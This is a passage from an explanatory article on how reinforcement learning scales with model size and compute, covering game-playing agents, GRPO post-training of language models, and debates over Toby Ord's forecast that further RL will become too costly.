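Even on StarPilot, the exponent ranges from 0.44 to 0.65, so it depends on more than the game. The studies used different algorithms and defined size differently. Zheng's team also trained separately for each budget, which avoids the snapshot problem and may explain part of the difference. If so, the lower exponents would parallel the correction in language modeling, but only a comparison with the same algorithm could confirm this.

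Elo ratings are also limited because they show which agent is likely to score higher, but not by how much or whether either agent can complete a particular task. Someone who needs to know whether a robot will drop fewer than one object in a hundred would learn little from a predicted gain of 241 Elo.

### When a larger agent falls behind

The Craftax trend includes a reversal at small budgets. The larger of two networks did better at 10¹⁴ operations, the smaller did better at 3 × 10¹⁴, and the larger did better again at 10¹⁵.

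Zheng and colleagues trace this to the game's rule that, on most levels, the agent must defeat at least eight enemies before it can go further. But on the first level the door to the dungeon is already open, so fighting earns rewards but is unnecessary. The door is surrounded by stone and hard to reach, so agents learn to fight first. Later they learn to enter the dungeon and largely stop fighting.

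An agent that replaces one skill with another can reuse the same weights and does not need a larger network. For the same compute, a smaller network also trains on more frames, which gives it a temporary advantage. The success rates support this account, since the agents began entering the dungeon and stopped fighting at around the budget where the smaller network began to outperform the larger one. The researchers call it a conjecture and did not test it by changing the rule about the door.

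The researchers compare the reversal to ray interference, a known problem in which learning from one source of reward suppresses learning from another. An agent that practises one skill may collect few examples of another, whereas a fixed dataset would keep supplying examples of both. The researchers conclude that scaling laws may not exist for every environment, since a different arrangement of rewards could cause larger or longer reversals.

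Board games provide a more lasting example. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained AlphaZero on Checkers and on Oware, a game in which players capture each other's pieces. The agents' ratings rose steadily with network size, then fell as the networks grew further. Other training settings produced higher ratings on Oware, so the agents had not reached perfect play.

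The researchers began with a theory of why smooth scaling occurs. If a network learns common patterns first and a larger network has room for rarer ones, many small improvements can add up to a smooth curve. This works if the patterns follow Zipf's law, under which the frequency of the nth most common item is roughly proportional to 1/n. The frequencies of positions in Connect Four and Pentago came close to Zipf's law, and AlphaZero generally had smaller errors on the more common positions.

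Oware is an exception to the pattern because pieces leave the board. Many different games end in the same few nearly empty positions, which therefore appear often in the training data. Large networks predicted these endings better than small networks but were worse at openings. The loss matters more than the gain, because the search can solve most endings without much help from the network, while good openings are essential.

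The largest Oware network improved on openings before getting worse at them, so it had enough capacity to learn them. Neumann and Gros suggest that the values of openings keep changing as the agent improves, while the results of endings are nearly settled. The network would then keep what it learned about endings and forget some of what it learned about openings. This explanation is incomplete, because removing late positions from the training data did not solve the problem.

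### Predicting data and compute for value-based agents

Rybkin and colleagues kept the network size constant and asked how much data an agent with a replay buffer needs to reach a chosen return at each replay ratio σ (updates per step). They fitted

D = D_min + (b/σ)^a

where D_min is the least data the task requires, and a and b are constants that depend on the task and the target return.

Suppose D_min is 200,000 steps and the rest of the formula equals 800,000/√σ. With one update per step, the agent needs 1 million steps and 1 million updates. With four, it needs 600,000 steps and 2.4 million updates. With 16, it needs 400,000 steps and 6.4 million updates. More updates per step keep reducing the data needed, but each further reduction takes more compute, and no number of updates can reduce it below 200,000 steps.

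A laboratory with a slow robot and cheap computing would choose a high σ, and one with a fast simulator would choose a low one. A laboratory that can measure data and computing in the same unit, such as money, can find the σ that reaches a given return on the smallest total budget. Rybkin and colleagues found that the best σ followed a power law in that budget. With three algorithms, including SAC and BRO, fits from small budgets predicted good values of σ for larger ones, again without extrapolating the return itself.

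The predictions depended on lowering both the batch size and the learning rate as σ rose. Smaller batches limit how often the agent reuses its data. Too much reuse can make a critic fit old records well but predict badly for the current policy. On average, the agent trains on each record σ · B times, where B is the batch size. With batches of 256, going from one update per step to four raises this from 256 to 1,024. Reducing the batch size to 64 would bring it back to 256.

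Fu and colleagues extended the analysis to network size. At any fixed σ, larger batches reduced the critic's training error for networks of every size. The largest batch that worked was smaller at high σ and larger for bigger networks, so the researchers fitted a law for batch size that depends on both σ and network size. They fitted another law for dividing compute between a larger network and more updates.

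This interaction makes the earlier experiments that enlarged only the critic harder to interpret, because a larger critic may need a larger batch as well as a different learning rate to perform at its best. Compute per update is proportional to both N and B, so doubling the network and its batch quadruples it. The larger critic is worthwhile only if it reduces the number of updates or interactions enough to compensate.

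## Why does reinforcement learning work on very large language models?

Most of the agents that learned from scratch had fewer than a few hundred million parameters, and many got worse as they grew, long before they reached that size. Laboratories now apply reinforcement learning to language models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, and the larger models usually end up better. The algorithms are closely related to PPO, whose performance collapsed with a larger policy on the Hopper robot, so the learning rule is unlikely to be the main explanation. Language models also start from a very different point and train under very different conditions.

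### Sampling and checking answers

A language model is already a policy. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every possible next token, and choosing a token is an action. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far. One round of RL post-training goes as follows:

1. Take a question with a known answer, such as a maths problem.
2. Let the model write several answers, each with its own reasoning. They differ because the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities.
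3. Have a program compare each final answer with the right one and give a reward of 1 or 0.
4. Calculate how much better or worse each answer did than the rest of its group.
5. Adjust the weights to make the tokens of the better answers more likely and those of the worse answers less likely.

The updated model then answers the next batch of questions. A common method for step 4 is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It gives answer i the advantage

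Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose GRPO samples eight answers to a question and gives a reward of 1 to the two that are right and 0 to the rest. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. If only one answer were right, its advantage would be 2.65, so GRPO reinforces a rare success more strongly. The group's mean replaces the learned baseline in earlier policy-gradient agents. GRPO applies the advantage to every token of the answer and clips the updates as PPO does.

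If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Chen, Gao and Wu (2026), in *CoScale-RL*, calculate how many of N answers carry a learning signal on average, when the model answers correctly with probability p:

N̂ = N · [1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ]

With eight answers and a success rate of 25%, the result is 7.2. With a success rate of 0.1%, it is 0.06, because more than 99% of groups contain no right answer. Chen and her co-authors estimate that a question this hard may need 10,000 or more answers for a stable gradient.

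### A starting policy that sometimes succeeds

An Atari agent that starts with random weights can score by accident, but a language model with random weights would almost never write a correct proof or calculation. RL post-training therefore depends on pretraining to supply some early successes. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi et al., 2026) tested this by training models to produce one particular film quotation. Before RL, one copy of each model was fine-tuned to produce the quotation more often and another to avoid it. The reward was 1 if the output contained the exact quotation and 0 otherwise, apart from a penalty for length.

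| Model | Unmodified, before RL | Unmodified, after RL | Raised start, before RL | Raised start, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |

The copies that avoided the quotation stayed at zero, and so did the unmodified Qwen3-8B, the largest model in the test. A slightly smaller model that started with a 3.5% chance of success learned the task almost perfectly. With such a sparse reward, the initial chance of success mattered much more than model size.

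A denser reward reduced this dependence. When the researchers also gave credit for outputs within a few letters of the quotation, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50%. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single competition problem, which asks how many integer pairs between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The model initially solved it in 3.9% of attempts. RL raised this to 10% when only the final answer counted, and to 92% when a second language model gave partial credit for five steps of the solution.

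Clay and colleagues conclude that dense rewards can teach behavior that the original model almost never shows. The maths result supports a slightly weaker claim, because the model already solved the problem about once in 25 attempts. A copy of the model trained to avoid the right answer still scored zero after RL with partial credit, although it learned some of the intermediate steps. The researchers were also able to design the partial credit around a known solution to one problem, which is much harder for thousands of different problems.

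### Pretrained features

Pretraining also gives a model useful internal features. Agents trained from scratch have to learn their own, and bad early features may be one reason the largest AdA agent needed a teacher.

The film-quotation test shows that good features are not enough for RL to work. The unmodified Qwen3-8B had everything it learned in pretraining, but RL with a sparse reward could not improve it because it never produced the quotation. It is harder to tell whether good features are necessary. Testing that would require comparing models that succeed equally often at the start but have features of different quality. Clay's team changed the starting success rate and left most of what pretraining had supplied in place, so their experiments do not isolate the effect of the features.

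### No critic and no bootstrapping

In earlier agents, the most persistent problems with larger networks involved critics that trained on their own predictions. GRPO has no critic, and each reward comes from checking a finished answer, so errors cannot build up from one value estimate to the next.

This makes the training problem much closer to pretraining. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, use a related method called MaxRL to show how close. Let p(x) be the probability that the model answers question x correctly. The direction that raises log p(x) fastest is

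∇ log p(x) = average of ∇ log π(y|x) over correct answers y

The right-hand side is the update for ordinary supervised training on the model's own correct answers. In the example with two right answers out of eight, MaxRL gives each right answer a weight of 8/2 = 4 and each wrong one a weight of zero. Averaging over all eight gives the mean of the two right answers' gradients. GRPO also makes wrong answers less likely, so its update does not exactly match the supervised one.

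Large networks had already trained well on fixed targets such as recorded actions, and MaxRL's targets are fixed during each update, although the data still change as the model improves. The derivation explains why removing the critic might help large models, but it doesn't test whether it does. A direct test would add a bootstrapped critic to a language model, change nothing else, and compare results with and without the critic at several model sizes. Neither Song's team nor the teams that measured scaling with GRPO ran this test.

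A language model's whole answer can count as one action, because each token fully determines the next state and only the complete answer receives a reward. Long answers therefore need not bring back the problem of long horizons, although Clay and colleagues note that a conversation can easily involve more than 10,000 token choices, compared with 250 to 3,000 actions in famous game-playing agents. The learning signal is still noisy, because GRPO gives useful and pointless sentences in the same answer the same advantage.

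### Fresh data and short training

Language models usually learn from answers that a very recent version of the model wrote. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested how recent that version should be. In their system, some processors write answers while others update the weights, so the answers lag slightly behind the current model. Allowing a lag of up to eight updates worked best. DQN's replay buffer reaches back 250,000 updates, far beyond the small delays tested here, so the experiment does not show what would happen with a large replay buffer.

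The programs that write answers and those that update the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Reducing this mismatch by using more precise arithmetic in the final layer raised the estimated maximum success rate of an 8-billion-parameter model from 52% to 61%. The fix made little difference to the same model once the researchers had improved the rest of their method, but it still helped a larger one.

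RL post-training is also short, which gives a network less time to lose plasticity. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Their longest run on the 8-billion-parameter model took 7,400 training steps, while a standard DQN run of 200 million frames makes about 12.5 million updates.

Khatri's team did vary the length of training. Their final method remained stable for 100,000 GPU-hours, but some alternatives became unstable after about 4,000. Repetition also matters. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, kept the total number of training examples constant and repeated smaller sets of maths problems more often. Using each problem 25 times did no significant harm, but using it 100 times led to overfitting. These results help explain why current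 runs are stable, but they do not show whether large models would remain stable over the millions of updates common in earlier agents.

### Do larger models learn faster?

Tan and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of sizes. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 maths problems, using GRPO and three runs per configuration. They defined the loss L as the share of 500 reserved problems that the model got wrong, and fitted

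log L = −k(N) · log C + E(N)

where C is training compute and N is the number of parameters. E(N) sets the starting level, and k(N) sets how fast the failure rate falls:

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

A fit to models with up to 32 billion parameters that had not yet received instruction training gave K_max = 0.152 and N₀ = 17.4 billion. The third column below is calculated from these values, and the last column shows the measured success rate after RL.

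| Parameters | k | Reduction in failures from 10 times the compute | Success rate after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.004 | 1% | 7.0% |
| 7 billion | 0.044 | 10% | 33.8% |
| 14 billion | 0.068 | 14% | 45.0% |
| 32 billion | 0.098 | 20% | 54.0% |
| 72 billion | 0.122 | 25% | 60.7% |

Larger models scored higher and improved faster, and a formula fitted to the smaller models predicted the 72-billion-parameter model's progress well. But the benefit of added size was shrinking. By this formula, even an infinitely large model would cut its failures by only 30% for each tenfold increase in compute. With small compute budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model beat the 72-billion-parameter one because it could complete more training steps.

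In an alternative fit, the most that RL could reduce the failure rate rose from 7 percentage points at 3 billion parameters to 33 at 32 billion, then fell to 31 at 72 billion. Only one model had more than 32 billion parameters, so the evidence for a limit is weak. Tan's team also used the same learning rate at every size, which may have disadvantaged some models, as it probably did in the early robot experiments.

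The same formula fitted Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, although the largest solved only about 50% of the problems. Larger models in both families were also pretrained with more compute, so the comparison changes both the network's size and the quality of its starting point. The gains were fairly specific to maths. Scores on code and science questions barely changed, and some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

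### A ceiling that depends on the model and the method

Khatri and colleagues used a different curve, which levels off. They modelled the success rate R after RL compute C as

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that produces half the possible gain, and B determines how sharply the curve rises. Suppose R₀ is 30%, A is 60%, C_mid is 2,000 GPU-hours and B is 2. The success rate is then 45% after 2,000 GPU-hours, 54% after 4,000 and 58% after 8,000.

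These experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the result at 100,000. The researchers also trained Llama-4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 experts that uses about 17 billion parameters per token. It had a much higher performance ceiling and overtook the smaller model with one-sixth of the RL compute.

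That is a large advantage, but it comes from comparing only two models, which differ in design and pretraining as well as size. Khatri and colleagues leave to future work a law that covers model size and pretraining compute. Their curve describes one model at a time and does not predict the ceiling of a model they have not trained.

The training method also changed the ceiling, the level at which RL stops helping, so pretraining alone evidently does not determine it. Different loss functions, larger batches, and letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 all raised the ceiling for the same starting model. Some of these choices looked worse early in training, so a short test could have led the researchers to reject them.

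The ceiling is hard to estimate before training gets close to it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the sigmoid with a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, and both fitted the observed results almost perfectly. Their forecasts were highly reliable in maths up to about twice the compute used for fitting, but varied more in coding and planning. Zheng's team checked its forecasts for game-playing agents at 100 times the compute used for fitting. Language models benefit more dependably from size than those agents did, but forecasts of their RL performance have been verified over a much smaller range of compute.

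### Can a small model catch up through RL?

Chen and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-0.5B Instruct, one of the weakest models in common use, and tested it on problems in combinatorics and probability. RL alone lowered its success rate on a subset of the MATH-500 benchmark from 24.7% to 20.8%, and raised it on problems from OpenMathReasoning from 2.6% to 3.5%.

They then trained the model on several worked solutions to each problem before RL, many of them written by a model with 32 billion parameters. During RL, they sampled more answers to the problems that needed them. Success rates rose to 40.7% and 14.2%, compared with 23.2% and 4.3% after training on the worked solutions alone. The model therefore gained most by first learning from a stronger model and then training with RL.

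In DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1, a 32-billion-parameter model did better after training on answers written by the much larger R1 than after large-scale RL applied to it directly. This suggests that a smaller network can carry out reasoning it would have trouble discovering for itself. It also suggests that large models are better at discovering good answers, although R1 had more pretraining as well as more parameters.

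### Dividing a fixed RL budget

A larger model needs more compute for every token, so a fixed budget buys fewer answers and fewer updates. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divide the cost of RL into three parts:

C_total = C_search + C_learning + C_reward

Reinforcement learning on a language model uses compute to write answers, judge them and update the weights. Researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on maths problems and compared ways of dividing the same compute budget among these tasks. No division or model size was best in every case. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the best runs used about 72% of compute on updates when simple rules judged the answers, but about 44% when a separate 7-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning.

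The best choice also depended on the goal, because the division that earned the highest reward during training did not always give the best answers on separate tests. Most of those differences were small, though. The best success rates for the five reward systems were between 69.8% and 71.4% on 500 questions, where sampling error alone is about 2 percentage points.

The experiments also sampled only two answers per question. With a right-or-wrong reward, GRPO can learn from a pair only if exactly one answer is right. If the model has probability p of answering a question correctly, this happens with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%, so on average at least half the pairs would provide no training signal. With larger groups, a different division of compute might work better.

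Tan and colleagues varied the group size from 4 to 32 answers for models with 7 billion parameters. Larger groups did better than smaller ones only when the compute budget was large. Other studies of group size, including a 2026 study of compute-optimal sampling by Cheng and colleagues, did not vary pretraining, so they cannot show how much of a model's later success comes from it.

### Varying the pretraining

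Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, varied pretraining directly by using chess instead of ordinary language. They first trained models to predict moves in human games, then to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they trained the models on chess puzzles with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 only if every move in the solution was right. The pretrained models had 5 million to 1 billion parameters, and the main RL experiments used four sizes from 20 million to 680 million.

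The success rate R after RL compute C followed

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C_ref is a fixed reference level of compute. The function f gives the success rate at C_ref, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. For example, if f is 40% and g is 5 percentage points, the success rate is 35% at a tenth of the reference compute and 45% at ten times the reference compute.

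Pretraining loss predicted the success rate after RL very well. The rank correlation between them had an absolute value of 0.93 at the lowest level of RL compute and 0.99 at the highest. The rate of improvement, g, depended mainly on how much data the model had seen in pretraining. More parameters also helped, but less. This pattern sometimes broke down on puzzles that the stronger models had nearly mastered, because they had little room to improve.

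The researchers then repeated the test with a language model of constant size. They saved a 1-billion-parameter model at 14 points during pretraining, between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, and gave each version the same fine-tuning and RL. Versions with more pretraining reached higher scores and improved faster, which parameter count cannot explain. Longer pretraining may have helped by giving the model better features, more frequent early successes, or both.

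Splitting compute between pretraining and RL worked better than using it all for pretraining. For the smallest chess model, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. RL worked poorly on a weak starting model, but once the model was good enough, further pretraining brought smaller gains.

### Does RL add abilities or draw them out?

These results can be read in two ways, which lead to different predictions. The first is that RL now scales with model size because researchers have removed the obstacles that held back earlier agents. The second is that pretraining scales with model size, and RL mostly helps the model use what it learned in pretraining more reliably.

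| Test | If RL itself scales with size | If RL mostly draws out pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Two sizes with equal pretraining loss | The larger model gains more from RL | Both gain about the same |
| Many attempts at each problem | RL increases the number of problems solved at least once | RL leaves this number about the same or lowers it |
| Problems the starting model almost never solves | Larger models increasingly learn them through RL | They remain out of reach without outside solutions or hints |

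The best-known evidence for the second reading is a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, described by Clay and colleagues. Models did better after RL when they had a few attempts at each problem, but the original models caught up as the number of attempts grew. A model that solves a problem with probability p solves it at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time. After RL, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 11% to 45%. With 100 attempts at each problem, however, its average chance of solving a problem at least once falls from 93% to 50%. RL has made the model more reliable but narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

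In chess, RL raised success on the first attempt at all four model sizes, but with 16 attempts the larger models barely improved and sometimes got worse. More pretraining often helped more than the same amount of RL. *Learning from Less* (Bauer, Walshe and colleagues, 2026) cites work that also fits the second reading, in which RL worked as well when it trained only a small correction to the weights as when it changed all of them. That would be surprising if RL had to build many new skills, though a small change to the weights can still have a large effect on behavior.

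Other results suggest that RL can do more than select from what the model already prefers. On easy chess puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On harder ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three choices, but it also strengthened wrong moves. Partial credit let Clay's maths model combine fragments of reasoning into complete solutions that differed from the one the researchers had supplied. These successes started from unlikely behaviour, and neither study shows RL creating a skill that was completely absent from the starting model.

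Both readings predict Tan's and Khatri's results, because the larger models in those studies also had better pretraining. The chess study comes closer to separating the two readings. Pretraining loss almost determined the success rate at a given level of RL compute, which favours the second reading. Parameter count also had a small additional effect on the rate of improvement, and this gives the first reading some support, at least for models of up to 680 million parameters.

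Pretraining and RL can partly overlap. Song and colleagues trained a model with 124 million parameters on reasoning puzzles, mixing worked examples into the last part of pretraining and continuing to use them during RL. With the same total compute, this model solved more puzzles than models trained in separate stages, both on the first attempt and within 16 attempts. The narrowing that Yue's team found may therefore come partly from training on rewards alone at the end. The experiment used one small model, so it does not show whether larger models would benefit more.

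## What does this imply for forecasts of AI capability?

Forecasts also depend on whether RL adds new abilities or mostly draws out those supplied by pretraining. If it mostly draws them out, its gains should shrink unless pretraining keeps improving. A larger RL budget could carry progress further without better pretraining if RL adds new abilities. Forecasters have used evidence about RL scaling to estimate how much compute a brain-sized agent would need and, more recently, how much developers can still gain by spending more on RL for language models.

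### Biological anchors

The best-known estimate for a brain-sized agent is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020). Cotra wanted to know when developers could afford to train an AI system that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method goes roughly as follows:

1. Use the human brain to estimate how many parameters such a system would need.
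2. Use a scaling law to estimate how much training a model of that size takes.
3. Multiply by an "effective horizon length", which is greater for tasks where feedback is late, rare or noisy.
4. Estimate when that much compute will become affordable.

The scaling law gives the best model size N for a compute budget C as N ∝ C^a. Cotra's method needs the reverse, C ∝ N^(1/a). For a model a million times larger, the result depends heavily on the exponent a:

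| Exponent a | Increase in compute |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 10^15 |
| 0.50 | 10^12 |
| 0.65 | 10^9.2 |
| 0.76 | 10^7.9 |
| 0.80 | 10^7.5 |

A millionfold increase in model size is roughly the step from AlphaStar's 139 million parameters to the 100 trillion or so connections in a human brain. With an exponent of 0.50, the usual figure for language models, that increase requires about 13,000 times as much compute as it does with 0.76, the fitted value for Dota 2. If training budgets grew fivefold a year, switching between these exponents would move the forecast by about six years. Even a small error matters, since lowering the exponent from 0.50 to 0.45 multiplies the required compute by more than 20.

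Hilton and colleagues found exponents for agents of about 0.4 to 0.8. These overlap with the exponents for language and image models, so they give no clear reason to treat agents differently in this framework. But the researchers do not trust the precise values, and the range leaves the compute needed for a model a million times larger uncertain by a factor of about 30 million.

They were more confident that the amount of training a model of a given size needs varies greatly between tasks. The gap between Dota 2 and identifying digits, for example, was 2,000-fold. An earlier study found that generative models needed only about 20 times as much training on small images as on language. Even with the right exponent, a forecaster who based an estimate on the wrong task could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

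The experiments also suggest a correction to the horizon step, because part of the experience required in the digit task was fixed regardless of the horizon. In the earlier example of 1 million interactions plus 10,000 for each step, a one-step task needs 1.01 million. Multiplying that by 1,000 gives about 1 billion for a 1,000-step task, which would actually need only 11 million, so multiplication would overestimate the requirement about 90-fold. Hilton and colleagues don't know how large the fixed part is in realistic tasks. They also left out rare rewards and the need to explore, which could raise the requirement again.

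This kind of estimate is harder to apply now that developers pretrain a model on text, where every token provides feedback, and add RL afterwards. A long horizon increases the compute needed for the RL stage but not for pretraining. Hilton's team trained all its agents from scratch and expected pretrained models to need less experience, so the requirements it measured are probably too high for agents built from language models.

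### A forecast from early 2023

In early 2023, a writer on the forum LessWrong reviewed the DreamerV3 and AdA papers and tentatively guessed that RL would still grow slowly compared with language models, including those trained on human feedback. However, the two papers led the writer to expect useful RL sooner than before. Companies could already turn money into better language models by buying chips and hiring engineers. They could do the same with RL if larger agents improved as reliably, and improved more than agents that simply trained for longer.

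The forecast has held up well for agents trained from scratch. AdA had 533 million parameters at the time. Later experiments used a SimBa critic of about 270 million parameters, an MR.Q agent of up to 362 million, and a SAC+BC network of 591 million that learned from recorded data. Language models, meanwhile, kept growing well beyond 100 billion parameters.

The forecaster did not anticipate that RL would grow inside language models, through rewards for answers that a program can check. By one outside estimate, the compute for this kind of training had risen about a millionfold by October 2025. The forecaster had treated language models separately, so the prediction was correct as worded, but anyone who took it to mean that RL would contribute little to AI progress would have been wrong.

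### Ord's argument that RL will soon cost too much

The millionfold estimate comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), who argued that such growth could not happen again. His argument runs as follows:

1. RL helps a language model mainly by letting it make good use of longer reasoning. In one comparison, RL improved answers of the same length somewhat, but reasoning for about 30 times as long improved them much more.
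2. More RL training is a poor substitute for more inference, the compute spent on running the finished model. Matching the benefit of 100 times more inference takes about 10,000 times more RL.
3. RL compares even worse with pretraining. Matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining, about the step from one GPT generation to the next, takes about a millionfold increase in RL.
4. RL has been a bargain only because developers started with so little of it.
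5. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, each further tenfold increase multiplies the whole training bill. Developers will then have to rely on longer reasoning, which they pay for every time someone uses the model.

The arithmetic behind the last two steps is simple. If pretraining costs 1 unit, total training compute grows like this:

| RL compute | Total | Increase over the previous row |
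|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Based on a chart from its launch, Ord thinks xAI's Grok 4 had already reached the third row by July 2025. He believed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind. Grok 4 trained on 200,000 GPUs. He calculates that a millionfold increase would mean replacing each GPU with five data centres of 200,000 GPUs and using five years of the world's electricity.

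### Do OpenAI's charts support the 10,000-fold figure?

The figure comes mainly from a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. The chart plots accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, against RL training compute in one panel and inference compute in the other. Both compute axes are logarithmic and, by Ord's reading, cover a factor of 100. Accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with more inference, but from about 33% to 66% with more RL.

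Assuming a straight-line trend, RL therefore added 16.5 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 60/16.5 = 3.6 tenfold increases, or about 4,300 times as much compute. A later OpenAI chart, for o3, shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. By the same method, going from 20% to 80% would take about 7,400 times as much compute.

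Accuracy cannot rise linearly forever, though, so it makes more sense to use the odds of a right answer. Going from 33% to 66% multiplies the odds by about 4, and going from 20% to 80% multiplies them by 16. The larger gain would therefore need two 100-fold increases, which gives Ord's figure of 10,000. The same method gives about 4,500 for the o3 chart, so his figure is a fair rounding of what the charts show, though somewhat high.

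The figure is less certain beyond these charts. OpenAI left the numbers off the o1 chart's compute axes, and both charts cover the same competition. Ord also notes that o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to match it on tests of coding and science. He would expect this if GPT-5 had received ten times as much RL as o3, but OpenAI has not said how much RL it used. The comparison fits his rule but cannot confirm it, because better pretraining could produce the same result.

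The millionfold figure is weaker still, because it depends heavily on one uncertain input. Ord relies on estimates by Jones and Epoch AI, a research organisation, that inference must grow about 1,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in training. He then squares 1,000 to get a million. But Jones's experiments with Hex found that ten times the training could replace about 15 times the search, which gives 15² = 225 for a 100-fold increase. Squaring 225 instead of 1,000 gives about 50,000. That is still a huge increase, but lowering the input by a factor of about four has lowered the result about twentyfold.

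### Is RL's slope really so much worse?

Ord attributed the poor scaling to how little information RL provides. In an earlier essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, he explained that pretraining gives the model something to learn from at every token, while RL may give it a single score for a long answer. He estimated that RL supplies less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining.

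A commenter named Jacob objected, in the LessWrong discussion of *How Well Does RL Scale?*, that a constant handicap cannot explain a shallower slope. Suppose performance is a + b · log₁₀ C. If RL wastes all but one part in 10,000 of its compute, performance becomes

a + b · log₁₀(C/10,000) = (a − 4b) + b · log₁₀ C

The curve moves down by 4b, but each tenfold increase still adds b. Ord accepted that his explanation did not have quite the right shape.

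The two then worked out a better one. During the training of DeepSeek's R1, answers grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. Performance that rises with the logarithm of the number of steps would then rise half as fast with the logarithm of compute as it would if answers stayed the same length. Jacob added that developers could avoid some of this by controlling the length of answers, and that better training data should also help.

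He guessed that the factor by which RL compute must grow for a given gain is the factor for pretraining raised to a power of 1.5 to 2, whereas Ord's figures imply a power of 3. A gain that takes 100 times more pretraining compute would then take 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL compute, instead of a million times more. Nobody in the exchange had data to settle the exponent, but much of Ord's forecast depends on it.

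Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) makes the related objection that data on RL scaling are limited and the slope depends on the algorithm. In one published comparison, a newer training method improved more than twice as fast as GRPO for each increase in compute. Doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold increases in compute required, so it would cut Ord's figure from 10,000 to 100 and leave RL no worse than inference. The comparison used far less compute than o1 or o3 did, so it shows only that his figure could change a great deal. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of the cost.

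### How much does longer reasoning really cost?

Another commenter on LessWrong argued that Ord had made the wrong comparison, because the purpose of RL is to let a model do what earlier models could not do however much inference they used. It therefore hardly matters whether inference is a more efficient way to gain a few points on a test. The commenter clearly doubted that Grok 4 before RL could match the finished model if given 100 times the inference, as it should if Ord's exchange rate between RL and inference held everywhere.

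Ord agreed that RL makes longer reasoning useful and said this was his point, because users then have to pay for that reasoning. He also conceded that his essay's line about losing the ability to turn compute into intelligence was stronger than he had intended. A preprint version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, concludes more narrowly that most further gains from RL will require much more reasoning and therefore much higher running costs.

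He doubts that customers will pay. Many people spend less than a dollar a day on AI. If the next large improvement needed 1,000 times as much inference, the same use would cost nearly $1,000 a day. The other commenter expected people to pay much more once models could do longer, more valuable tasks. This seems more plausible for businesses than for ordinary subscribers, and Ord himself allows that fields such as coding may be an exception.

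Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million for the same score, which cut the cost to about a third after allowing for its higher price per token. A threefold drop in eight months is about fivefold a year, the low end of Epoch AI's range.

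At Epoch AI's rates, a 1,000-fold extra cost would disappear in three to four years. Ord assumes that efficiency improves about threefold a year, in which case it would take six years. The two sides therefore disagree more about how quickly the cost of longer reasoning will fall than about whether it is expensive now. Epoch AI also cautions that small models trained to copy large ones tend to be brittle and may do better on benchmarks than in real use.

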